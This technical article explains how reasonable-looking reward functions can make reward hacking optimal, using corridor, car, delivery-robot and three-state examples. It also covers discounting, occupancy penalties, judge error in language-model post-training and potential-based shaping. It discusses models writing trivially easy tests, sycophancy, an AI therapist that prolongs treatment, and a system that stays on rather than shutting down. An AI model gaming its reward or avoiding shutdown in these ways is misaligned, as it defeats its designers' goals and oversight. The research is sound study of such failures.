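# Immediate reward and long-run value: why harmless-looking reward functions can contain exploits

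## Step rewards, long-run value and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Engineers have used it to build champion Go players, control plasma in experimental fusion reactors and train language models to write code. The designer writes a reward function, which scores each of the agent's actions, rather than spelling out how to do the task. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to increase its total score. A reward function can look reasonable for every action and still give the highest total to behaviour that nobody wanted.

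The standard description is a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in some *state*, such as the position on a chessboard or the angles of a robot's joints. The agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a *step reward*, a single number for that transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may include chance, as in "go left seven times in ten". Many tasks are divided into *episodes* with a beginning and an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze, while others run continuously.

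Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the step rewards over an episode or a lifetime, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In a task that never ends, it keeps the sum of rewards finite. Similar values of γ can have very different effects, and Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends converting them into time. For a self-driving car that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.9 cuts a reward to a tenth of its weight after about 2 seconds. With γ = 0.99 this takes 23 seconds, and with γ = 0.999 it takes nearly four minutes.

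*Value* is expected return. There are two standard value functions, one for states and one for actions, and both depend on the policy π that the agent follows afterwards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take action a, then follow π]

E stands for the average over any randomness. Q^π(s, a) is the expected step reward for action a plus γ times the expected value V^π of the next state. So an action that gives no immediate reward can still have a high Q if it leads to a state with high value.

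Chess shows why algorithms optimize return rather than the next reward. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the natural reward function for the game: 1 for a winning state, −1 for a losing one and 0 for all others. Protecting the queen earns no reward and has value only insofar as it helps the player win. With γ = 0, the agent would have no reason to prefer one move over another until the game was about to end. Training with γ = 0, or with only near-term rewards, is called *myopic training*. It is much easier because there is no need to work out which early move deserves credit for a late success. Knox points out that if γ made no difference to the best policy, everyone would set it to 0 to avoid having to assign credit.

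### A two-cell corridor

Suppose an agent is two cells from a goal. Each step towards the goal gives a reward of +1, and each step away gives 0. Reaching the goal gives a further +10 and ends the episode. These rewards look harmless because the largest single reward is for reaching the goal and moving away earns nothing.

Going straight gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 1 + 10 = 11 on the second, so its return is 1 + 11γ. Stepping forward and back for ever, without arriving, gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so its return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

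| γ | Go straight to the goal | Step back and forth for ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 10.90 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 11.45 | 10.26 |
| 0.99 | 11.89 | 50.25 |
| 0.999 | 11.99 | 500.25 |

The two returns are equal when 11γ² + γ = 11, at γ ≈ 0.956. Every row uses the same reward table, but the best plan is to walk to the goal when γ is below that value and never to reach it when γ is above.

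The Q values in the middle cell, next to the goal, show how a learning algorithm would find the loop. Suppose the agent currently walks straight to the goal. Finishing from the middle cell is worth 11. Stepping back and then walking straight is worth 0 now plus γ times the value of the starting cell. At γ = 0.95 this is 10.88, so finishing is better. At γ = 0.99 it is 11.77, so one detour is better. The comparison has the same result each time the agent returns to the middle cell. The agent can therefore learn to circle endlessly just by finding that one more detour is better than finishing, without having to discover endless circling as a scheme.

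A myopic agent never uses this exploit. It compares an immediate reward of 1 with 0 in the starting cell and 11 with 0 in the middle cell, so it walks to the goal.

Knox uses nearly the same step rule, without the arrival bonus or any discounting, as an example of a misaligned reward function, and asks whether an agent that maximises it would ever finish. His repair is to pay −1 for every step until the goal, so that the return is simply the time taken with a minus sign. Every loop then costs something. (A designer who wants to keep paying for progress can use potential-based shaping, which charges for retreat as well.)

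The flip is awkward in practice because people often choose γ for reasons unrelated to the task. Knox separates a problem-side discount factor, which is part of the definition of good performance, from an algorithmic one, which engineers tune to keep learning stable. The algorithmic factor is usually 0.99 or below in the papers he has seen, and never above 0.999. An engineer who raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 in the corridor, hoping for a more far-sighted agent, changes which behaviour is best without changing the reward function, so a reviewer who reads only the reward function will miss the change.

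### Two senses of "value landscape"

People use "value landscape" in two senses. In one, the policy π is fixed and the height at each state s is V^π(s). For the agent that walks straight to the goal, with γ = 0.99, the height is 11.89 in the starting cell and 11 in the middle cell. The landscape slopes down towards the goal, which is another way to see why the agent benefits from retreating.

In the other picture, each point is a whole policy, and the height is that policy's expected return. For a neural network, the landscape has one dimension per adjustable parameter, and training adjusts those parameters to try to raise the return. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) examined this landscape for a simulated humanoid. It was fairly smooth when estimated from many trial runs, but with the few that training normally uses, it looked so jagged that good policies couldn't be told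 apart from bad ones. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted returns along the direction in which training would move. In almost every environment it covered, it found occasional cliffs, where the return rises briefly and then drops sharply.

*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi et al., 2019) studies the map from each policy to its value function. It shows that if policies differ in only one state, their value functions lie on a line segment, along which all the state values rise or fall together. The corridor has such a segment, made up of the value functions of policies that always step forward from the starting cell and differ only in their chance of finishing from the middle cell. At γ = 0.99, the starting cell's value rises from 11.89 if the agent always finishes to 50.25 if it never does. Nearly all of this increase comes as the chance of finishing approaches zero.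 If the agent has a 50% chance of finishing each time it is in the middle cell, the starting cell's value is only 12.64.

So an exploit can be the optimal policy even when small policy changes towards it raise the expected return only slightly. A noisy learner might then take a long time to find it, or never find it. Showing that an exploit is optimal therefore doesn't show that training will reach it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, then sometimes jumps to a much better one with quite different behaviour. Their theory therefore assumes nothing about the path training takes.

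### What counts as an exploit

The *true reward* is what the designer wants, expressed as a reward function, even if only in imagination. The *proxy reward* is the reward function that training uses. An *exploit*, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns a high proxy return but that the designer would reject if they understood it. This follows the definition in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Usage elsewhere is loose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming, reward overoptimization and reward tampering among the synonyms and near-synonyms.

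Farquhar and colleagues divide exploits into two kinds. In a *single-step* hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. The usual example is a chatbot that gets a good rating for telling a user what he wants to hear. In a *multi-step* hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. The corridor loop is a multi-step hack, because stepping back earns nothing and a single step forward is what the designer hoped for. Another example is one of Farquhar and colleagues' own test cases, in which a model writes tests that are correct but trivially easy, then writes code that passes them.

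The division matters because setting γ = 0 removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but not for single-step ones. If a faulty sensor in the corridor gave a reward of +2 for standing still in the starting cell, the myopic agent would stand still. Farquhar and colleagues also expect multi-step hacks to be harder to spot, because there are many more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. They propose a training method that optimises one step at a time and bases the reward on an overseer's forecast instead of the outcome.

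Whether an exploit has one step or several depends partly on how the designer divides behaviour into steps. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the agent could react to. Wang and colleagues write the reward for a language model as r(x, y), one score for a whole answer y to a prompt x, so a three-page answer containing a bogus proof is a single step. If the designer scores each line of the proof separately, the same text becomes a sequence of steps with a return to maximise. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, reports that several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more, but only the steps an exploit needs count towards the definition.

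The criterion "would reject on understanding it" also can't be used in a proof. Skalse and colleagues offer a formal substitute. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), that is, if switching from π to π′ raises the expected return under the first reward function but lowers it under the second.

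This is strict, because a pair can be hackable even when full optimisation would do no harm. In the corridor at γ = 0.95, the best policy goes straight to the goal. Suppose there is a wall behind the starting cell. An agent that pushes against the wall nine times in ten before it sets off has a proxy return of 7.90, while the endless loop has 10.26. The pair is hackable because the loop has the higher proxy return, but any designer who cares about arrival prefers the first agent, which eventually reaches the goal.

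Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a definition of this kind rules out nearly every usable proxy. It also fails to separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones, because optimising the true reward with its sign reversed makes things worse too, but nobody would call that hacking. They start from a *base policy*, meaning the kind of ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy would. With ordinary walking as the base policy, the corridor counts as hacked at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.95, which seems the more natural verdict. However, the verdict now depends on the choice of base policy and is known only after optimising. Skalse and colleagues'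 condition is harder to satisfy, but if it held, it would give assurance whatever path the training took.

### What the evidence can establish

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. An exploit is therefore almost always possible, but the theorem doesn't cover how likely training is to find one or how much damage would follow. They also acknowledge that their definition of unhackability is conservative.

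Simulations can show that training finds exploits, because the experimenter writes both the proxy reward and the true reward and can watch the proxy rise while the true reward falls. Laidlaw and colleagues showed this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in the training of a language model on human feedback. How often hacking appears in such work depends on which proxies the experimenter chose, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common it is in practice. A controlled comparison can also identify a cause. Farquhar and colleagues trained on the test-writing task under the ordinary objective and under their myopic one, with ten random seeds each, so a difference between the two sets of runs is hard to attribute to chance.

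In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand anecdotes of surprising behaviour, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They mostly left out demonstrations staged to provoke bad behaviour, so the collection is good evidence that exploits arise in many branches of the field even when nobody is looking for them. It can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur, because they chose the cases for being surprising and nobody counted the uneventful projects.

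Studies of the people who write rewards or rate behaviour can find a mistake before any training happens. Finding out whether the mistake does harm requires further computation or training an agent. For systems that can influence their users, nobody has written down the true reward, so much of the argument has to rely on simulated users.

Benchmarks do give rates for particular models on particular tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the worst-case reward-hacking gap in long coding projects grew from 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines to 100 points for those over 25,000. Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Of the 20 tasks that *SWE-Marathon* audited, 15 had at least one run in its "attempt" tier and 10 had at least one in its "exploit" tier, but no run delivered an exploit that earned reward.

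## How sensible step rewards make a bad policy optimal

Step rewards that look sensible can go wrong in at least four ways. The agent may earn the same reward repeatedly. It may prolong an episode if every reward is positive, or rush to end it if every reward is negative. The designer may have rewarded a useful step as if it were the goal. Or the reward function may be wrong only in states that rarely appear in the designer's data.

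### When another lap beats finishing

Suppose an agent could finish its task from its present state and collect a return of F. It could also go round a cycle of k steps that leads back to the same state, with a discounted reward of C for one lap. One lap followed by finishing gives C + γᵏF, because the lap delays the finish by k steps. This beats finishing at once when

C > (1 − γᵏ)F

The right-hand side is the value lost to the delay. Circling for ever gives C/(1 − γᵏ), which exceeds F under the same condition. So an agent that gains from one lap does best by never finishing, as in the corridor, where C = γ, F = 11 and k = 2.

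The table gives the lap reward, as a share of F, above which circling wins.

| γ | 2-step lap | 10-step lap | 100-step lap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 19% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Even a finishing bonus a hundred times larger than any reward for progress may not prevent circling. At γ = 0.999, repeating a two-step lap forever is worth more than finishing if each lap earns more than about a five-hundredth of the bonus. Without discounting, any lap with a positive total is worth repeating. A time limit prevents endless circling, but an agent that can keep track of the time still does best to circle until it has just enough steps left to finish.

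Raising the bonus is a fragile fix because the required bonus grows with γ. Ensuring that no lap has a positive discounted total is more robust.

This can happen even when nobody has written a reward for progress. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward rises with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analysed a common version in which the reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative because D lies between 0 and 1.

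The example has a start, a middle state and a goal, and the expert goes straight from start to goal through the middle. Suppose the agent steps back once from the middle to the start before it finishes. The backward step earns about zero, because the expert never takes it. The step from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D = 1/2. The finishing step makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The rewards for these two steps, −ln(1 − D), are 0.69 and 1.10. The straight path earns more only if the first reward is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the second, which is about 2% of the second at γ = 0.99. The first reward is 63% of the second, so the straight path earns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

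The problem remains even though the discriminator keeps learning and the rewards change as the agent does. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, D would be 1/2 for both forward steps, and each would earn a reward of 0.69. A detour would then increase the return whenever γ was above about 0.62, so at the usual values of γ, training would push the agent away from a perfect copy.

### The sign of the rewards and the end of an episode

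Knox's fix for the corridor, a reward of −1 for every step, gives every lap a negative total. It also gives the agent an incentive to end the episode any way it can.

A simulated car is thirty steps from its destination. The designer gives −1 for each step, +5 for arriving and −20 for a crash, which ends the episode. A crash is by far the worst single event, but the best policy is to crash at once, because that totals −20, while driving to the destination totals −30 + 5 = −25.

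The two options tie at 25 steps. A tester who always starts the car 20 steps away will compare −15 for driving with −20 for crashing and miss the fault, which appears only on trips longer than 25 steps. Discounting also affects the result. At γ = 0.99, the thirty-step trip is worth −22.3, which is still worse than crashing. At γ = 0.95, it is worth −14.6, so the car keeps driving. The total penalty for a trip at −1 a step can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A crash penalty above that limit removes the incentive to crash at every distance.

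A bonus for every step survived has the opposite effect. It is a natural reward for a robot learning to balance, because falling over ends the episode. But if the robot also has a job to finish, finishing ends the bonus too. The lap condition then applies, with each step counting as a lap. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of +1 per step forever is worth 100, so the robot does best to put off finishing unless the reward for finishing is more than 100.

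Both effects come from the convention that everything after the end of an episode counts as zero. Formally, the agent enters an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave and where every reward is zero. Zero is the best available reward if every other step has a negative reward, and the worst if every other step has a positive one.

Kostrikov and colleagues found both biases in the reward formulas of adversarial imitation learning. The formula −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it acts as a survival bonus. Another common choice, log D, is always negative, so it favours ending the episode early. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from an expert, so the rewards are mostly negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

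The sign of the reward can produce much of the performance that people credit to learning. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator at D = 1/2 at every step, so that it carried no information about the expert, and trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on the always-positive formula. It reached about a third of the expert's score, more than direct copying of the expert's actions achieved. Hopper's task rewards survival, so the bias toward longer episodes happened to help.

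The same always-positive formula failed on tasks where speed mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual-reality headsets show a simulated robot arm how to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. Even with 600 demonstrations, an agent trained with this formula did not learn the behaviour at all.

Their remedy is to let the discriminator score the absorbing state too, so that the agent learns a reward for having finished. In the three-state example with a perfect copy, finishing then earns 0.69 at every later step, forever, which at γ = 0.99 raises F from 0.69 to 69.3. A two-step delay now loses 1.38 instead of 0.014, while a detour still earns only 0.69, so the agent finishes. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly from the same sort of noisy human demonstrations. The remedy relies on recordings that show when the expert stops.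 A designer who writes rewards by hand has no such recordings and has to decide what the end of an episode is worth.

### Paying for means as if they were ends

People often reward a situation because of what it usually leads to. A designer may do this to speed up learning, and a rater may do it without noticing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which a very small reward of this kind produces the worst possible policy. Such a reward can look harmless because the agent receives it for being where a person would want it to be.

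They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited run, without discounting. Let r be the true reward and r\* the highest average that any policy can achieve. The *relative value* V\*(s) adds up how far the rewards exceed r\* at each step, if the agent starts in state s and follows the best policy. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies by average reward. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy is simply the value function.

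The example has three states. The true reward is 0 in the *common state*, −1 in the *instrumental goal* and a large number M in the *terminal goal*. The agent can move or stay. An attempt to move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental goal. Moving from there always leads to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, the agent returns to the common state whatever it chooses. The agent is much like a prospector who searches for a long time, does the hard work of digging, finds gold and then has to start searching again.

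Let M = 100 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 in 102 steps, so r\* ≈ 0.97. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 at every step, the lowest possible average.

If we set the common state's relative value to 0, the instrumental goal's is 97.06 and the terminal goal's is 99.03. The instrumental goal's value is so high because an agent already there has skipped a wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.97. In the next table, the reward includes a little of this value, with c = 1 and k = 0.

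| β | Proxy reward, instrumental goal | Proxy reward, terminal goal | Proxy average, always moving | Proxy average, staying at instrumental goal | True average of the policy that wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.00 | 100.00 | 0.97 | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 3.90 | 99.95 | 1.02 | 3.90 | −1 |
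| 1 | 97.06 | 99.03 | 1.92 | 97.06 | −1 |

The switch comes at β ≈ 0.0203. In the row for β = 0.03, the agent can collect the reward of about 2 for the means at every step, but the reward of about 100 for the end only about once in 102 steps. The reward for the means therefore has to beat an average of only about 1 per step, although the priorities would look sound to a reviewer comparing 2 with 100.

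For large M and small ε, the switch happens at roughly β = ε + 1/M. A larger prize therefore reduces the tolerance for conflation, but never below about ε. The prize also has to be hard to return to.

Marklund and colleagues prove the general version as their Theorem 1. For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. Their proof assumes ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². At M = 100, these conditions cover only β above 0.3, so the theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the direct calculation.

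The discount factor also affects which policy is optimal. Under the proxy with β = 0.03, an agent at the instrumental goal can move on or stay there for ever. At γ = 0.9, moving on is worth 98.5 and staying is worth 19.4, so the agent moves on and collects the prize. At γ = 0.999, moving on is worth 1,097 and staying is worth 1,942, so the agent stays. The optimal choice changes at about γ = 0.99.

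Two further theorems concern rewards that a program learns from people's choices. In the usual method, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The program then fits a reward function to these choices, on the assumption that the chance of picking a clip depends on the sum of its rewards. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that people add the value of the clip's final state to that sum. Van Roy illustrates the difference with a robot looking for treasure. If neither clip reaches the treasure, people would have no preference under the usual assumption, but they are likely to prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

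Theorem 2 shows that the usual method then learns a reward equal to the person's value function, up to a constant. If people judge value correctly, this means β = 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and clips that each show one transition, with both clips in a pair starting from the same state. The comparisons must also link all the states, directly or through a chain. Because the reward of the shared starting state cancels out, only the difference in value between the two end states can explain a choice. The program has no term for value, so it records this difference as reward.

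Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state example. The best policy under it has a true average of −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, if M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/100, any M above about 1.01 is enough. Unlike Theorem 1, this result doesn't require a huge prize or a very long wait, because the conflation is complete.

Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value. Marklund and colleagues still expect severe misalignment in that case, though Theorem 3 doesn't cover it. Van Roy describes a possible fix, which is to include the end state's value in the model of human choice and learn the reward and the value function separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example even a small amount of value left in the learned reward is enough to cause misalignment.

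They suggest that an environment is vulnerable when it has two properties:

- some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often;
- other states have high value and allow frequent visits, but pay well below the average reward.

Their hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI's reward function is based on comparisons of professional transcripts, it is likely to reward the one-minute successes. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the best policy might be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. They make a similar argument about shutdown. If the designer wants the system to switch itself off and the reward function rewards steps towards that, the system may earn more by taking such steps forever and staying on.

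Marklund and colleagues state that Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example. They leave a general theorem to future work and expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards. The two properties therefore suggest where to look for trouble, but nobody has proved that they are sufficient. Some practical support comes from game-playing agents, which have stalled at rewarded subgoals in much this way.

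### Small average errors in rarely visited states

A designer who can't inspect every state will usually test a reward function on a sample of behaviour and accept it if the average error is small. But training changes the behaviour, and the agent may end up spending most of its time in states that were rare in the sample.

Suppose a delivery robot's ordinary policy chooses at random, at each step, between waiting (reward 0) and delivering (reward 2). The robot gets stuck against a wall on one step in 2,000, and once stuck it backs out with probability 1/2 at each step, so it is stuck about 0.1% of the time. The true reward for being stuck is −10, but a faulty sensor makes the proxy reward +3. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere else.

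On the robot's ordinary behaviour, the proxy's average error is 13 × 0.001 = 0.013 a step, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.92. But the best policy under the proxy is to stay stuck after the first accident. The error is then 13 a step, a thousand times the average on ordinary behaviour. This is a single-step hack, so setting γ = 0 wouldn't help.

The size of the increase depends on how much more time the new policy spends in the faulty state. Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. They use the *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time (discounted, in their version) that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the ordinary, or base, policy. Then

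true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's occupancy, the share of time it spends in each state and action, has moved from the base policy's. It is 1 less than the sum, over all states and actions, of the new share squared divided by the old share. It becomes very large when the new policy spends a lot of time where the base policy spent little.

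The delivery robot's rewards depend only on its state, so the share of time it spends in each state is enough to compute χ². For a robot that stays stuck, χ² is 999 and the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 11.1 standard deviations; it actually falls by 10.4. For a robot that always delivers when it can, χ² is about 1 and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.66; the actual gain is 0.94. A designer who maximises the proxy minus a suitable multiple of √χ² would get the robot that delivers.

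The guarantee holds only for policies that keep to states and actions the base policy sometimes visits. It also doesn't imply that a better policy exists. The right penalty size depends on ρ, which a designer can estimate only with some access to the true reward.

Developers of language models already use a related penalty, KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can support a guarantee like theirs when behaviour extends over many steps. The delivery robot shows why. If it changes only what it does when stuck, and backs out one time in 10,000 instead of one time in two, it is stuck 83% of the time and earns a true average of about −8.2. Its KL penalty, before any weighting, is about 0.58 a step. Always delivering is a real improvement, but its penalty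 is larger, at 0.69. The χ² penalty on occupancy is nearly 700 for the robot that stays stuck and 1 for the one that always delivers.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in simulations. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training method | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) |
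| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, only the occupancy penalty clearly improved on the base policy, and its results came close to those from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty avoided harm but missed most of the possible improvement. It is also harder to apply because it needs an extra network to estimate the occupancy. Choosing the best strength for either penalty required knowing the true reward, which a designer normally would not.

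When a language model's whole answer is a single step, the two kinds of penalty coincide, but rare errors still matter. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A language model produces a good answer with probability 1 − p and one of K bad answers with total probability p. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, but an automated judge gives 0 to a good answer and +m to a bad one. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × judge's score), where η is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

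Let p = 0.001 and m = 0.5. The judge's mean squared error on the original model's answers is only 0.00225. After training, 13% of answers are bad at η = 10 and 96% are bad at η = 20. The judge doesn't change during training, so testing it on the original answers would give the same low error each time.

If experts label 1,000 of the original model's answers to correct the judge before training, there is a 37% chance that none of those answers is bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed if each one corrects the judge only on the answer it belongs to. With K = 1,000 and η = 20, even 1.8 million labels on the original model's answers would, with 95% probability, leave at least 21% of the trained model's answers bad. A dozen uncorrected bad answers are enough to cause this, although the original model gives each one only once in a million answers.

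They propose *envelope sampling*, which chooses answers to label according to where training might lead. It starts from a model trained on the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to that model's rarer answers. In the same example, about 20,000 labels are enough if the envelope is wide enough. A real judge would probably generalise from each correction, so both methods would need fewer labels in practice. In tests on drafting clinical notes and on sycophancy, labelling the original model's answers left the reward hacking in place, while labelling envelope samples reduced it. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's scores. They admit that a developer typically can't verify this.

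The same paper links judge error to *regret*, meaning how far the trained model falls short of one trained on the true reward:

regret ≤ (η/2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's error

The variance comes from the labelled sample. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a model's probability of giving an answer to that answer's probability in the sample, across the trained model, the ideal model and those in between. In the example with η = 20 and an uncorrected judge, the variance on the original model's answers is about 0.0022, but the coverage factor is 957. The formula allows a regret of up to about 21, while the actual regret is 1.3. The limit is therefore loose, but it explains how a tiny error can go with a large regret.

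*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a similar idea for rewards learned from a fixed dataset. A *greedy* policy treats the learned reward as correct, so its guarantee depends on how well the data cover every action that some candidate reward function might rank first. A *pessimistic* policy lowers the estimated reward of actions whose rewards are uncertain, and its guarantee requires good coverage only of the actions that are actually best. This condition is much easier to meet, but the paper notes that pessimism is harder to implement.

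## Which reward changes keep the ranking of policies intact

An agent that gets a reward only at the goal has almost nothing to learn from until it happens to arrive there. Designers therefore add rewards for apparent progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*, and the corridor showed how this can go wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for how promising each state looks, and adds the following to the reward for every move from s to s′:

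F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly speaking, the agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays for moving back.

### The corridor repaired

Suppose the corridor's designer keeps the +10 for arrival but replaces the +1 for each forward step with shaping based on the potential Φ = −(distance to the goal). Φ is −2 in the starting cell, −1 in the middle cell and 0 at the goal.

| Move | Old progress reward | Shaping reward at γ = 0.99 |
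| --- | --- | --- |
| Start to middle | 1 | 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1.00 |

Going straight to the goal collects 1.01 + 0.99 × 1.00 = 2.00 in shaping reward. Stepping back and forth forever collects about 0.04 per lap, which also adds up to 2.00 after discounting. Only going straight earns the goal reward, so it is worth 11.90 in total, compared with 2.00 for stepping back and forth.

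The two shaping totals agree because the sum telescopes. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, so every path from s₀ gets the same −Φ(s₀), which is 2 in the starting cell. For any policy π,

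shaped Q^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state can't change which action is best. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because action values shift this way under every policy.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that no loop becomes profitable relative to the original task. This is more careful than saying, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no shaping reward, which is true without discounting but not here, where each lap from the starting cell earns 0.04. In the lap condition, C > (1 − γᵏ)F, shaping adds −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s) to the lap reward C and −Φ(s) to the finishing return F. Both sides of the inequality therefore change by the same amount,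 so shaping can't make an unprofitable lap profitable.

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, V\*. With Φ = V\*, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of exactly zero and every worse action has a negative one, so even a myopic agent would act well. Marklund and colleagues' harmful proxies included V\* as the reward at every step, whereas shaping rewards only changes in V\*. Nobody has V\* before solving the task, so designers approximate it. Klassen describes a grid in which an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Reaching the goal takes roughly the distance divided by 0.8 steps, and the potential is the negative of that estimate.

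### The sense in which the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes an adversary who, given any shaping reward that isn't potential-based, can find a decision process in which that reward changes the optimal policy. The designer's own task may not be such a process.

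For example, the corridor's old +1 rule is harmless at γ = 0.95 when the goal reward is 10. If the goal reward were only 5, going straight would be worth 6.70, less than the loop's 10.26. A designer can use the +1 rule safely if the size of the goal reward is known, but needs a potential for a shaping rule that works with any goal reward.

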